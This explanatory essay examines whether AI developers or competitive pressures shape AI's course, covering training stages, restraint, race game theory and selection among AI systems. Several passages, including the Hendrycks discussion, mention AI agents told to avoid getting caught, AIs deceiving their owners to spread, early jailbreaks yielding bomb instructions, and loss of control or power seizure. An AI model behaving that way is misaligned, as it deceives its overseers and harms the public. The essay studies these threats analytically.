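# Whether AI developers control where AI goes, or markets and rivals do

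## What it would mean for developers to control where AI goes

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Only a few companies can build one, partly because of the cost. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert survey of the field, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars. As of December 2026, the main American developers are Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. The main Chinese developers include Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, and France has Mistral.

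People disagree about how much AI developers control where the technology goes. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argues that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it and of the societies that govern it. Others think that markets, rivals and states decide, and that a developer that holds back only loses its place. The extreme form of that view is technological determinism, which *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises and defines as the idea that technology follows its own internal logic and dictates social change.

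### How a frontier model comes about

AI development depends on compute, the computing power that trains and runs models, which developers get from specialised chips. Nvidia is a major supplier, and *AI in 2026* (Shivam, 2026) describes how Google and Microsoft spent the year expanding their own chip lines. A developer could hold back by buying fewer chips, but someone else would probably buy them.

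Next comes pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training. Staff collect and clean an enormous body of text, images and other data, and the model learns from it, in the case of text by predicting what comes next. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a run lasts weeks or months and occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. The product is a base model, which has broad knowledge but still needs a good deal of work before customers can use it. There are two obvious ways to hold back at this stage. The developer can leave dangerous material out of the data, or it can start the run later, as Anthropic did when it moved its next run from November 2026 to January 2027. (Small-scale research inside the company carried on, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期* (2026).)

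Later training, called post-training, turns the base model into something usable. Developers train it further on chosen examples and use reinforcement learning, which rewards the outputs they want and penalises the ones they don't. They alternate between training and testing until the model meets their specification. At this stage, a developer can halt a run or train the model to refuse certain requests. Much of the work on alignment, the effort to make an AI system pursue the aims its developers intend, also happens here, but that work starts earlier. In its safety documentation for GPT-6 Astra, a flagship model from September 2026, OpenAI lists alignment improvements from the make-up of the pretraining data to the grading in reinforcement learning.

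A developer who delays either pretraining or post-training will slow progress very little if the other stage does more to make models capable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, found that recent gains had come increasingly from post-training and from extra compute at the time of use, and less from making models bigger. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), writes that pretraining produces the intelligence and the other methods mostly harness it. He also reports that OpenAI's pretraining progress sped up steeply during 2026, so the February finding may already be out of date. Even if Pachocki is right, a developer who delays pretraining can still improve the models it already has.

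Developers also have staff and outside testers try to find out what a model can do and whether they can make it misbehave, and use the results to make decisions about its release. Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that OpenAI slowed the release of Astra to add safety tests after finding that the model's hacking skills could reach the level OpenAI's own rules call "critical".

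A company can also use a model in-house before releasing it, or without ever releasing it, and outsiders see very little of this. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes developers increasingly using highly capable models to automate AI research, with limited outside oversight. The worry is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building more capable AI systems. If a company withholds a model from the public but uses it to help build its successor, the frontier still advances, out of public view. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) makes much the same point, that decisions about internal use now determine what later public systems can do. Restricting internal use is therefore a separate form of restraint, and probably an underrated one. Anthropic is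 trying a small version of it. Mynavi News reports that for 14 days after training ends, the company will keep any model that advances the frontier out of research on making the next generation more capable, while still allowing safety and security work with it.

Developers can release a model in several ways. A hosted model runs on machines operated by the developer or its partners, and customers use it over the internet, so the developer can monitor its use, change it or switch it off. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model, and the developer can't recall them. A developer can also stop short of a full launch by releasing a model gradually or only to selected users. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) includes these options among the strategies that different levels of risk may call for.

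### Existence, timing, behaviour and access

A developer who holds back at one of these points influences some outcomes but not others. The outcomes to distinguish are whether a capability is ever developed, when it arrives, how the system that has it behaves, and who can use it.

A single developer has less power than one might expect over which abilities come to exist, even in its own models, because developers don't choose abilities one by one. Pachocki tracks a measure called perplexity, which falls as a model gets better at predicting text it has not seen before, and new abilities have appeared as perplexity has fallen. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* gives the figures on a logarithmic scale. The model behind the original ChatGPT stood at about 0.99 and could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could reason usefully in steps. Abilities in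 cybersecurity and mathematics that OpenAI regards as transformative appeared below 0.8. These are one company's numbers on its own test set, and Pachocki says it was not obvious in advance that those abilities would appear at those levels. He expects more abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68, but OpenAI does not know what they will be. Filtering the data may remove some dangerous knowledge. Beyond that, a developer can only choose whether to train a better predictor, and if it decides not to, it has no say over whether another company does.

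Developers only partly control timing. A company decides when to release its own systems, but when a capability becomes available to the world also depends on everyone else who is close to having it.

Developers have the most control over how AI behaves, at least for their own models and as far as their training methods work. Most of the control Amodei claims for developers is of this kind. He writes that in a world where a sizable number of actors can build powerful AI, the "how" matters enormously, and his examples are safeguards against misuse, careful training and a willingness to hold a model back when something looks wrong. He claims less control over whether AI is developed, since he thinks stopping or pausing development is infeasible, as well as undesirable.

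A developer can give users different levels of access to the same underlying model. In November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 for general use and Claude Mythos 5.2 mainly for organisations that pass its verification programmes. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) describes Mythos as the same underlying model with fewer safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. A developer can restrict access this way only while it hosts the model. Even then its control is incomplete, because a competitor can copy some of a closed model's abilities without its parameters through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one.

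### One company, an industry or a government

One developer, developers acting together, or governments could control any of these four things. A developer on its own can only exercise unilateral restraint, which means holding back without any agreement that others will do the same.

Developers acting together could in principle do more. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed common limits that companies would commit not to cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, backed him, according to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*. Pachocki did not specify what the first limit should be or when it might apply.

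Governments, unlike companies, can forbid a training run, demand an inspection, or use export controls to limit foreign sales of advanced chips and chipmaking machines. But they may not use these powers fully. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) treats it as an open question whether the European Union's AI law covers models that a company uses only in-house. In the United States, legislation has largely stalled, though Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, thinks that could change once Democrats take over both houses of Congress in January 2027. Amodei has asked for a law that would let the authorities block training, internal use or release.

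The claim that where AI goes is beyond anyone's control is much stronger than the claim that it is beyond a developer's control. According to *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), the political scientist Allan Dafoe argued in 2015 that everyone may be free for a while to make uncompetitive choices, but economic and military competition still constrains the outcome on a large scale. If he is right, one company probably can't resist that pressure for long, but a limit on all companies might still work. Similarly, a quota might save a fish stock that a single boat can't save by staying in harbour.

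But governments compete too. Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that the risk becomes very small only after many years of slowdown. America's lead over China is, in his view, much shorter than that, so a government that slowed only its own companies would likely fall short too. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a research group that wants an international deal. Someone who expected the safety problems to be solved in a year or two would worry less about how short the lead is.

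### The pressures on a developer

The outside forces in the argument are rivals, buyers, investors, staff and states. Rivals get the most attention. In his earlier essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) warned that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom. Releases are also frequent, with 12 major models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta between 7 October and 18 November 2026, according to Amar Ujala's Hindi news report *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026).

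Buyers also push developers to offer frontier models. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence*, a study of its business customers, found that weekly requests per active user to its frontier models grew 3.5-fold between 20 April and 22 November 2026, while requests of all kinds grew only 1.4-fold. OpenAI sells these models and studied its existing customers, so the figures may not apply to everyone else. They suggest, though, that a firm without a frontier model would lose some of its keenest customers.

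How much investors constrain developers is less clear. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq in November 2026, having repeatedly warned investors that it would have to balance safety against its commercial interests, according to the Greek newspaper report *Anthropic* (Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος, 2026). Its shares rose 5% on the day it announced the delay to pretraining. One day's trading in a new and volatile stock proves little, but investors did not immediately punish the company. They still expect growth in return for their money, and Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points to the tension this creates for Elon Musk, who endorsed Amodei's call to slow down although his own company, xAI, had raised $20 billion to speed up its AI development.

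Competition for staff can also spread responsible practices between developers. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice afterward. Amodei is a chief executive describing his own firm's good influence, so his account warrants some caution. But if it is even partly true, one developer's choice can change how other developers' models behave, which gives a developer more influence than the simple picture of a replaceable firm suggests.

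States make laws about AI, but they also buy it and control access to it. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) noted that on 3 September 2026 the Pentagon affirmed its ban on Anthropic's Mythos.

### The difference a choice makes

The counterfactual effect of an act of restraint is the difference between what happened and what would have happened had the developer chosen otherwise. Suppose a firm delays a model by six months, and a rival releases an equal one two months into the delay. The public waits two extra months. In a simple case like this, the extra wait is the shorter of the firm's delay and the rival's lag.

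Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a scornful write-up of Amodei's second essay, reports his estimate that the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If the nearest rival is three months behind, a six-week delay by the leader postpones a new capability by the full six weeks, but a two-year delay postpones it by only three months, because the rival then gets there first. A company already behind the leader could stop permanently without changing the date.

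The rival's lag can change, however. Some competitors keep up by fast following, which means using what the leader has already shown to work, at lower cost. Distillation is one form of this. It needs a stronger model to learn from, so, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes, it can't directly advance the state of the art. If a rival depends on copying the leader's new model, it has to wait as long as the leader does, and the public waits the whole six months. The lag can also shrink if a competitor sees an opening and hurries.

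The rival's model might be equal in ability but have weaker safeguards, or it might be open-weight. The delay would then have postponed the capability by two months but made the outcome worse on behaviour or access, and measuring its effect only in months would leave that out. Two months may still matter. Semafor reported that OpenAI at first limited Astra to businesses so that they could fix vulnerabilities in their systems. Even a few weeks' head start helps with that.

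## The argument that alignment research assumes control developers lack

If alignment research succeeded completely, any developer who wanted to could build an AI system that pursued the aims they intended. That would still leave a lot open, because some developers might not want to, and others might feel they couldn't afford to. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Alignment research tells a willing developer how to shape an AI system.
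2. Competition, customer demand and governments decide which systems companies build and people use.
3. So solving alignment need not settle where the technology goes.

Hardly anyone denies that alignment methods need a developer willing to use them. The dispute is over how far competition, demand and governments determine where AI goes. In the strong version of the argument, they determine it entirely, so no choice by a developer matters. In the weak version, they determine much of it, so alignment is necessary for a good outcome but not sufficient. Both versions imply that alignment alone is not enough, so it is tempting to argue for the weak one and then act as though the strong one were true.

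The assumption that developers control where AI goes belongs to a particular plan, in which a careful company aligns its own AI and the world turns out well as a result. It is a little unfair to attribute that assumption to alignment research itself, since someone can develop a vaccine without assuming that everyone will take it.

### Simultaneous invention

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) give the most extreme defence of step 2 in *The future of AI is already written*. The three founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate the whole economy. They compare humanity to a stream that reaches the valley floor whatever barriers people put in its way. They argue that whatever any one developer prefers, somebody will build AI agents that replace workers outright, because such agents will be far more useful than tools that assist people. Someone with a better vacuum cleaner still has to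 clean each room, whereas a firm with a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms without sending anyone.

Their main evidence is that people often independently invent the same thing at about the same time. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France both worked out how to make aluminium by electrolysis of aluminium oxide dissolved in molten cryolite. Hans von Ohain in Germany reportedly ran his first jet engine in March 1937, and Frank Whittle in Britain ran his in April. On 14 February 1876 Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer filed a patent application for the telephone, and Elisha Gray's lawyer filed a notice of an almost identical design. Barnett and his co-founders quote the sociologist Robert K. Merton, who thought that multiple discovery was the normal pattern in science and that one-off discoveries were the exceptions that needed explaining.

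This is good evidence that a single inventor is replaceable. If Bell had given up in January 1876, the telephone would probably have arrived only slightly later. The leading American AI developers seem rarely to be more than a few months apart, so they are in much the same position. But these cases only show what happens when one inventor drops out and another carries on. They don't show what would have happened if Bell and Gray had both stopped, or if a government had forbidden both to continue. A law covering every frontier developer would be a case of that kind.

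A list of simultaneous inventions also leaves out what people could have invented but didn't, and what they invented and then neglected. Barnett and his co-founders try to avoid this problem by comparing societies that had no contact. When Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish had developed separately for more than 10,000 years, yet both had irrigation, street grids, the concept of zero, currency and tax collectors. Luke Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, a reply to the Mechanize essay, responds that the Aztecs knew about the wheel but put it on children's toys and moved their goods without it. Some historians blame the lack of suitable animals, though Drago points out that a handcart doesn't need one. He adds that Greeks built a mechanical computer for tracking the heavens in the second century BC, and that nobody built anything as complex until at least the fourteenth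 century AD. Movable type also complicates their argument. Printers in China had it centuries before Gutenberg, but it changed much less there than in Europe because casting type for thousands of characters was so laborious.

Someone who believes that technologies arrive inevitably can reply that wheels, computers and printing all spread in the end. Drago objects that this makes the thesis impossible to test, since any missing technology may not have arrived yet. He has a point, and if the thesis only holds over centuries, it is also of little use to someone deciding what to do about AI this year. Barnett and colleagues infer from Nvidia's revenue that enough compute to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. They take this as a sign of how quickly invention follows once its prerequisites exist. But two years is a long time in AI, long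 enough for a government to do a lot.

Drago also argues that people's choices have changed when AI arrives. Google published the design of the transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, when keeping it secret might have been more profitable. OpenAI began as a non-profit, and its donors pledged a billion dollars without expecting a return. Drago thinks that decisions like these brought general AI forward by decades. That is hard to verify, and even if he is right, it doesn't follow that a developer can hold the technology back. One company can speed up a technology because others can copy its work, but delaying it requires every company that is close to building it to wait.

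We can learn even less about design from simultaneous invention. Hall and Héroult invented the same process because there are few good chemical methods of making aluminium, but there are probably many ways for an AI system to respond when someone asks for help with a weapon. Simultaneous invention is also weak evidence about how a technology will be used, since countries with the same knowledge of nuclear physics have made very different decisions about nuclear power.

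### Technologies that people did restrain

Barnett and colleagues argue that nuclear power is a weak counterexample because a country without it can burn coal or gas. A technology is easy to restrict, they say, when something else does the job about as well and nearly as cheaply. They consider nuclear weapons a better test, since these have no substitute and many countries built them despite international efforts to stop them. They admit that human cloning looks like a real counterexample, but argue that it would take decades or even centuries to give anyone a competitive advantage and has been feasible for only about a generation.

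These replies narrow the claim to technologies that offer quick and overwhelming economic or military advantages. This is reasonable, and AI that could do most jobs would surely qualify. The danger is that people will decide which technologies qualify after seeing which ones got built, and Drago accuses Mechanize of this. He also thinks energy is a bad example for Mechanize to use. Governments and investors supported renewable power through a long period when it was uncompetitive, until it could compete with fossil fuels on cost. He calls this differential technological development, which means deliberately speeding up a safer technology so that it arrives before a more harmful one or displaces it. So when a technology lacks substitutes, people may be able to change that.

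Encryption is probably the Mechanize founders' best historical case. In the 1990s the United States classified strong encryption as a munition and promoted a chip with a back door for the government. The effort collapsed within five years, as the software spread over the internet. But anyone could copy encryption software for free, while few can afford to train a frontier model. The case is a much better guide to what happens after a company releases an open-weight model than to whether a company can build one.

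The founders concede that people may be able to delay or regulate a technology, but they think people can't give it up altogether. So even the most determined defenders of step 2 don't claim that no choice matters, and most of what people in AI policy are fighting over is the kind of delay and regulation that the founders concede may be possible.

Mechanize also has a commercial interest. Its essay ends with a job advertisement, and Drago thinks a company that truly believed its goal was inevitable wouldn't need to recruit for it. That isn't quite fair, because the founders say openly that they want to hasten the outcome. His observation about pay is more telling. Meta reportedly offered one AI researcher a billion dollars, then raised the offer by half a billion when he refused. Companies don't pay that much for people they can easily replace. If so few people can advance the frontier, losing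 some of them could slow a developer down more than the story of the telephone suggests.

### Customers, regulators and the few firms they deal with

In 2024 Matthew Barnett, writing alone, had made a more modest argument, which defends step 2 for the values AI systems will have but not for whether anyone will build them. He assumes that researchers solve the technical side of alignment, and argues that market forces and regulation will then shape the systems' values more than the developers' own values will. A company that doesn't give customers what they want usually loses them to one that does, and every company has to obey the law. He saw both pressures already affecting GPT-4.

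Barnett thinks many people picture AI development in two stages. In the first, markets and laws shape today's limited systems. In the second, one team builds the first truly general AI and gives it the team's own values. He doubts the second stage will come, because he expects AI to become more general gradually, with no system that is clearly the first. If he is right, the character of a chief executive matters less than the institutions around the company. Success in alignment would even strengthen his case, because better methods would let a company give its customers more exactly what they ask for.

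Barnett himself raises the obvious objection that very few firms can build frontier AI. A developer pays for training once, however many customers it serves, so the biggest firms can spread the cost over the most customers. This makes it hard for newcomers to catch up and may protect leading firms from competition. In the extreme case, a government could take over AI development and run it as a monopoly. Barnett also grants that developers may become very rich, which would give them considerable political power, but he still thinks their values will play a relatively minor part.

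A concentrated market gives developers less freedom than one might expect, at least when the firms are closely matched. Even four or five such companies can compete hard, because a dissatisfied customer needs only one good alternative. A developer's freedom also depends on what customers want. Hardly any ask for help making a pathogen, so a company that refuses loses almost no business, but it may lose a lot if it refuses to let its system run a whole department without human supervision. So developers are probably fairly free to restrict some of the most dangerous kinds of misuse, but much less free to limit how quickly people hand decisions to machines.

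Concentration also means that a government has fewer companies to inspect and that the companies have fewer rivals to reach an agreement with. But Barnett also assumes that markets and governments will keep constraining companies as they do now. A developer with much better AI than everyone else might become too powerful for its customers or its government to discipline. Its own values would then matter a great deal, and whether it had solved alignment would matter even more.

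### Natural selection among AI systems

Step 2 also has a Darwinian version. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that if some developers build AI systems that put human interests first, others will build systems with fewer ethical constraints that outcompete them. Natural selection can occur outside biology as long as systems differ from one another, later systems resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread faster than others. He thinks AI will meet all three conditions.

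In his example, a responsible company tells its AI agent not to break the law, while a less responsible one tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent has more options, so it will tend to do better, and other companies will copy it. The example also shows why having few developers may not prevent selection. Even if everyone bought from the same developer, customers would adapt the model in different ways, and the adaptations would compete.

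Hendrycks bases the general claim on the Price equation, a mathematical description of how a trait changes in a population. For AI systems it looks like this:

change in average z = Cov(w, z) / W + E(w × d) / W

Here z is a system's score on some trait, w is the number of successors it leaves, W is the average of w, and d is the average difference in the trait between a system and its successors. Cov and E stand for covariance and average. The Cov term measures selection, and it is negative if systems with more of the trait leave fewer successors. The E term measures how the trait changes as developers make new systems out of old ones, and alignment work acts on this term.

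An invented example shows how the two terms interact. Suppose that half of all systems are careful (z = 1) and half are careless (z = 0), and that a careful system leaves 1 successor on average while a careless one leaves 1.2. If every successor is like its parent, the careful share falls from 50% to about 45.5% in one generation and keeps falling toward zero, which is the future Hendrycks fears. Now suppose that one in ten successors of careless systems is careful, because their developers have picked up a safety method from somebody else. The careful share then rises to about 50.9% in one generation and eventually settles at 60%. If more than one in six were careful, the careful share would rise toward 100%, even though careless systems still had the competitive advantage.

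So his conclusion depends on how strong the competitive advantage is and how easily safety methods spread, and nobody has measured either for AI. Hendrycks instead offers a historical trend. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could read. In the 2010s developers turned to deep learning, which produced systems that were more versatile but less well understood. Large language models then showed abilities that their makers hadn't expected, and within days of ChatGPT's release users had got bomb-making instructions out of it. The trend is real, but it doesn't quite show careless developers beating careful ones, because deep learning won by working better and careful developers adopted it too.

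Selection can also favour safety when buyers want it. Hendrycks accepts that some economic incentives to make models safer exist, but in 2023 he thought the desire for performance outweighed them. He also warns that a system can spread by *appearing* useful. Buyers can only reward the safety they can see, so an AI that deceives its owner skilfully may do as well as an honest one. Still, he allows that unprecedented global coordination could stop the competition that drives selection, and he proposes remedies that include regulation and better design of AI agents' motivations.

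### The race to the top

The spread of safety methods is central to Amodei's defense of his company, Anthropic. When he writes that the risks depend on the people who build AI, he includes the influence each company has on other companies' models. He thinks Anthropic can reduce the risk from everyone's models through what he calls a "race to the top". Other companies can adopt the safety methods Anthropic publishes, and they can copy its practices to avoid losing recruits to it. The public can also oversee the industry better once a company shares detailed analyses of the risks.

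The publishing part is easy to believe, at least for methods that cost little. A company that never planned to be careful may still use such a method once it is published, especially if it improves the product. The hiring part depends on Amodei's own account. He writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, many of whom joined because of some responsible practice, but he calls the practice only "X" and names no company that copied it. Zvi Mowshowitz likes the idea but describes how it could go wrong. Candidates who want to seem like a good fit for Anthropic have a reason to praise X whether or not they care about it, and rival companies may then overestimate how much X matters to recruits.

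At least one practice has recently spread from one developer to another. In autumn 2026 Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the company with access like an employee's, and OpenAI then made the same commitment. Mowshowitz welcomed both commitments but found that neither company was giving evaluators everything it had promised, because each had intellectual property to protect. The case suggests that a practice can spread but weaken in the process. It doesn't prove that Anthropic's example caused OpenAI's commitment, since OpenAI may have had its own reasons.

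Mowshowitz's main objection is that Anthropic's strategy speeds up AI development. Amodei admits that the race to the top works better for the company in the lead, and that being ahead also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic is racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, in order to run its race to the top, drawing other companies into both races. He thinks this is not worth it, because he considers even Anthropic's safety standards woefully inadequate. He adds that a company can set a good example from second place. Amodei agrees but says the effect is weaker. Neither says how much weaker, though their disagreement largely depends on it.

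This objection counts against fatalism. If leading speeds up the field, then a developer's decision to lead affects when powerful AI arrives, and the strong version of the argument is false. But the objection also reveals a limit to the race to the top. Other companies will readily copy a practice that barely affects their competitive position, but they can lose their place if they go slower. Slowing down is therefore much harder to spread by example, and Amodei himself now wants legislation for it.

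### When every system does as it is told

Jan Kulveit and his co-authors argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control of their future even if the race to the top succeeded and every company used the best alignment methods. They defend step 3 directly, writing that methods for aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions "are not sufficient".

The paper starts from the observation that economies and governments serve people partly because they need them. About 60% of American GDP goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse orders. In the paper's scenario, AI does nearly all of this work. Each company replaces its staff because its competitors are doing so, and a company that insists on close human supervision falls behind. Workers lose their wages, and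 so lose their influence as consumers. A government that lives on taxes from AI profits has less reason to care what its citizens think, and the paper compares it to states that live on oil revenue and can ignore their people. All of this could happen even if every AI system followed its instructions perfectly.

According to the paper, government intervention can move the problem elsewhere. If the state shares out the wealth that AI produces, citizens come to rely on a state that no longer depends on them. Meanwhile, companies that profit from replacing people can use the money to influence policy and public opinion.

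In this story the pressure falls on everyone who uses AI, not only on the companies that build it, so a developer can do little about it by acting responsibly. That makes it the best argument that alignment isn't enough, but it rests on a large assumption. *Why do we need social singularity?* points out that gradual scenarios of this kind assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If that progress were interrupted, the pressure to replace people would ease. Obedient AI systems could also help people notice what was happening and organise against it. Kulveit and his co-authors are pessimistic about coordination, but they don't regard the outcome as settled. They propose measuring how much influence people are losing, limiting the influence of AI and strengthening human control over institutions.

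### Chance, scale and mistakes that nobody can undo

Individuals sometimes change history. On 26 September 1983 the Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm and didn't report an attack. He was right, and may have prevented a nuclear war. During the Cuban missile crisis another Soviet officer, Vasili Arkhipov, refused to agree to the launch of a nuclear torpedo. People who reject the image of the stream like these examples because they show how much can depend on one person at the right moment.

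Both officers, however, were deciding how to use a technology, not whether it should exist, and neither made nuclear weapons any less likely to spread. Allan Dafoe's 2015 account helps explain why. He argues that competition constrains outcomes on a large scale, because societies that turn down a powerful technology tend to lose ground to those that accept it, a process he calls military–economic adaptationism. This supports step 2 over large scales and long periods, but leaves plenty of room over smaller and shorter ones for choices like Petrov's.

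But competition can correct an unusual choice only if there is a later round. If Petrov had reported an attack and a nuclear war had followed, competition between the survivors would not have brought back the world that existed before. Similarly, if an AI developer loses control of a very powerful system, or uses one to seize power, the long run that the theory describes may never arrive. The more someone worries about irreversible mistakes, the less it should reassure them that competition will make everyone's choices come out the same in the end.

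The strong version of the argument, that no developer's choice matters, therefore fails. A dangerous system is still dangerous if someone else invents it, and a few months' delay or a better safeguard may be enough to prevent an irreversible mistake. The weak version, that alignment isn't sufficient, holds up. Alignment is necessary if people are going to build very powerful AI, since market forces and laws can't give a system good values if nobody knows how to. But somebody also has to pay for it, competitors have to adopt it, and people have to keep some say over what obedient machines are used for. An alignment researcher who accepts this has a reason to care about cost as well as quality, because a method that careless companies will adopt may do more good than a slightly better one that only careful companies will pay for.

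## Why a cautious developer may still race: two models and an experiment

A developer can think AI is dangerous, be ready to pay for safety, and still cut corners because it expects a less careful rival to win otherwise. Game theorists study choices like this, where each player's result depends on what the others do. Their models make it clearer which beliefs would justify racing, though they can't predict what a company will do.

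### A race in which safety costs speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e is enmity. A team with e = 0 values a rival's success as much as its own, while a team with e = 1 considers it as bad as a disaster.

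Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. The leader would like to be completely safe, but the runner-up might then overtake it by taking fewer precautions. To overtake a leader whose safety is s, the runner-up has to drop just below s − Δ. Its AI would then work with a probability of almost s − Δ, and that is also its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, it expects s(1 − e). So it stays back as long as

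s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

The most safety the leader can choose without falling behind is therefore s = Δ/e, or complete safety if its lead is at least e.

With a lead of 0.2 and e = 1, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. If e = 0.4, its safety is 0.5 and the chance is 50%. If e is 0.2 or less, the leader can take every precaution and still win. A close rival who hates losing is enough to produce the 80% risk, even if the leader isn't reckless.

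This model gives some support to Amodei's view that a careful company does more good when it leads, since a bigger lead allows more safety. But each team's capability is set by chance, so the model leaves out Mowshowitz's objection that a company chasing the lead draws others into the race.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that information about capabilities can raise the chance of disaster. For two teams with e = 1 and capabilities anywhere between 0 and 2, that chance is zero according to their formulas if neither team knows any capability, even its own. It is 33% if each team knows only its own capability, and 42% if both know everything. A team that knows only its own capability cuts corners when it is weak, but a weak team wins only if every other team is weak too. When everything is public, the leader cuts corners whenever the runner-up is close, which happens more often than every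 team being weak. Complete ignorance is always safest in the model, but public information can be safer than private information when enmity is low and cutting corners gains a team a lot.

In 2013, "Racing to the Precipice" described AI researchers as almost completely ignorant, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Developers now publish test scores with most major releases, so the paper's public-information case, in which every team knows how capable the others are, is probably the better guide.

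More competitors usually raise the chance of disaster. With five teams in the same example, the three figures become 60%, 67% and 67%. But more competitors can lower it when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters much more than risk-taking. If capabilities range up to 10, going from two teams to five cuts the chance of disaster from 1.3% to 0.5%, because the winner is then more likely to be a strong team that doesn't need to take risks.

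These percentages are useful because they show the direction of the effects and that a team's safety depends heavily on somebody else. They aren't forecasts, since nobody knows how to measure a company's capability and its safety on the same scale.

### When racing pays

In a simpler model, a developer and its rival can each slow down or race. The payoffs are invented, with the developer's listed first in each cell and its rival's second.

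| | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer slows** | 6, 6 | 0, 10 |
| **Developer races** | 10, 0 | 4, 4 |

If the rival slows, the developer gets 10 by racing and 6 by slowing. If the rival races, the developer gets 4 by racing and 0 by slowing. Racing is better either way, so both race and get 4, although they would have gotten 6 each if both had slowed. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

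Now suppose that if anyone races, there is a probability p of a disaster that leaves each developer with a payoff of −20 instead of any gain. Racing against a rival who slows is then worth 10(1 − p) − 20p, or 10 − 30p. That is less than the 6 from slowing too if p is above 2/15, or about 13%. So a developer that puts the risk above 13% and trusts its rival to slow should also slow, out of self-interest alone.

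If the rival races, though, the developer gets 4 − 24p by racing and −20p by slowing. Racing is better for any p below 1, and a worse disaster wouldn't change that, because the developer faces the same risk of disaster whatever it does. This is the most respectable argument for racing. A developer can accept everything safety researchers say about the danger and still conclude that its own restraint would achieve nothing.

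At p = 20% the table looks like this:

| | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer slows** | 6, 6 | −4, 4 |
| **Developer races** | 4, −4 | −0.8, −0.8 |

Each developer now wants to do whatever the other does, so the outcome depends on how much they trust each other. A developer should slow if it thinks its rival is at least 62% likely to slow. If p were 50%, that threshold would fall to about 15%. A developer that is more afraid of disaster therefore needs less trust in its rival to slow down.

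The argument for racing changes if a second racer adds to the danger. If the risk is 20% with one racer, slowing alone is worth −4 and racing is worth 4 − 24q, where q is the risk with two racers. Slowing is therefore better if q is above one third. The developer's choice depends on how much danger its own racing adds, not only on how dangerous AI is.

The model by Armstrong and colleagues gives one reason to think a second racer could add a lot of risk. A leader with a close rival cuts its precautions, so if the runner-up drops out, the leader can be more careful. With e = 1, widening the lead from 0.2 to 0.6 cuts the chance of disaster from 80% to 40%. Dropping out only helps if the leader wants to be careful. If the leader would be reckless anyway, the runner-up gives up its chance of winning and reduces the risk very little.

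Nobody has measured p. The closest thing to an estimate comes from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 272 experts in late 2025. On average, the experts gave competition between AI developers or states a 16.6% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years if companies and governments carried on as they were. The 95% interval, 12.0% to 21.6%, includes the 13% threshold. But the experts counted a loss of more than $100 billion as catastrophic, and a state that expected to dominate the world by winning might well accept that loss. The estimates are also opinions, and the panel's estimate was no higher than 10% if people took practical steps to reduce the risk.

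### The case for racing and its critics

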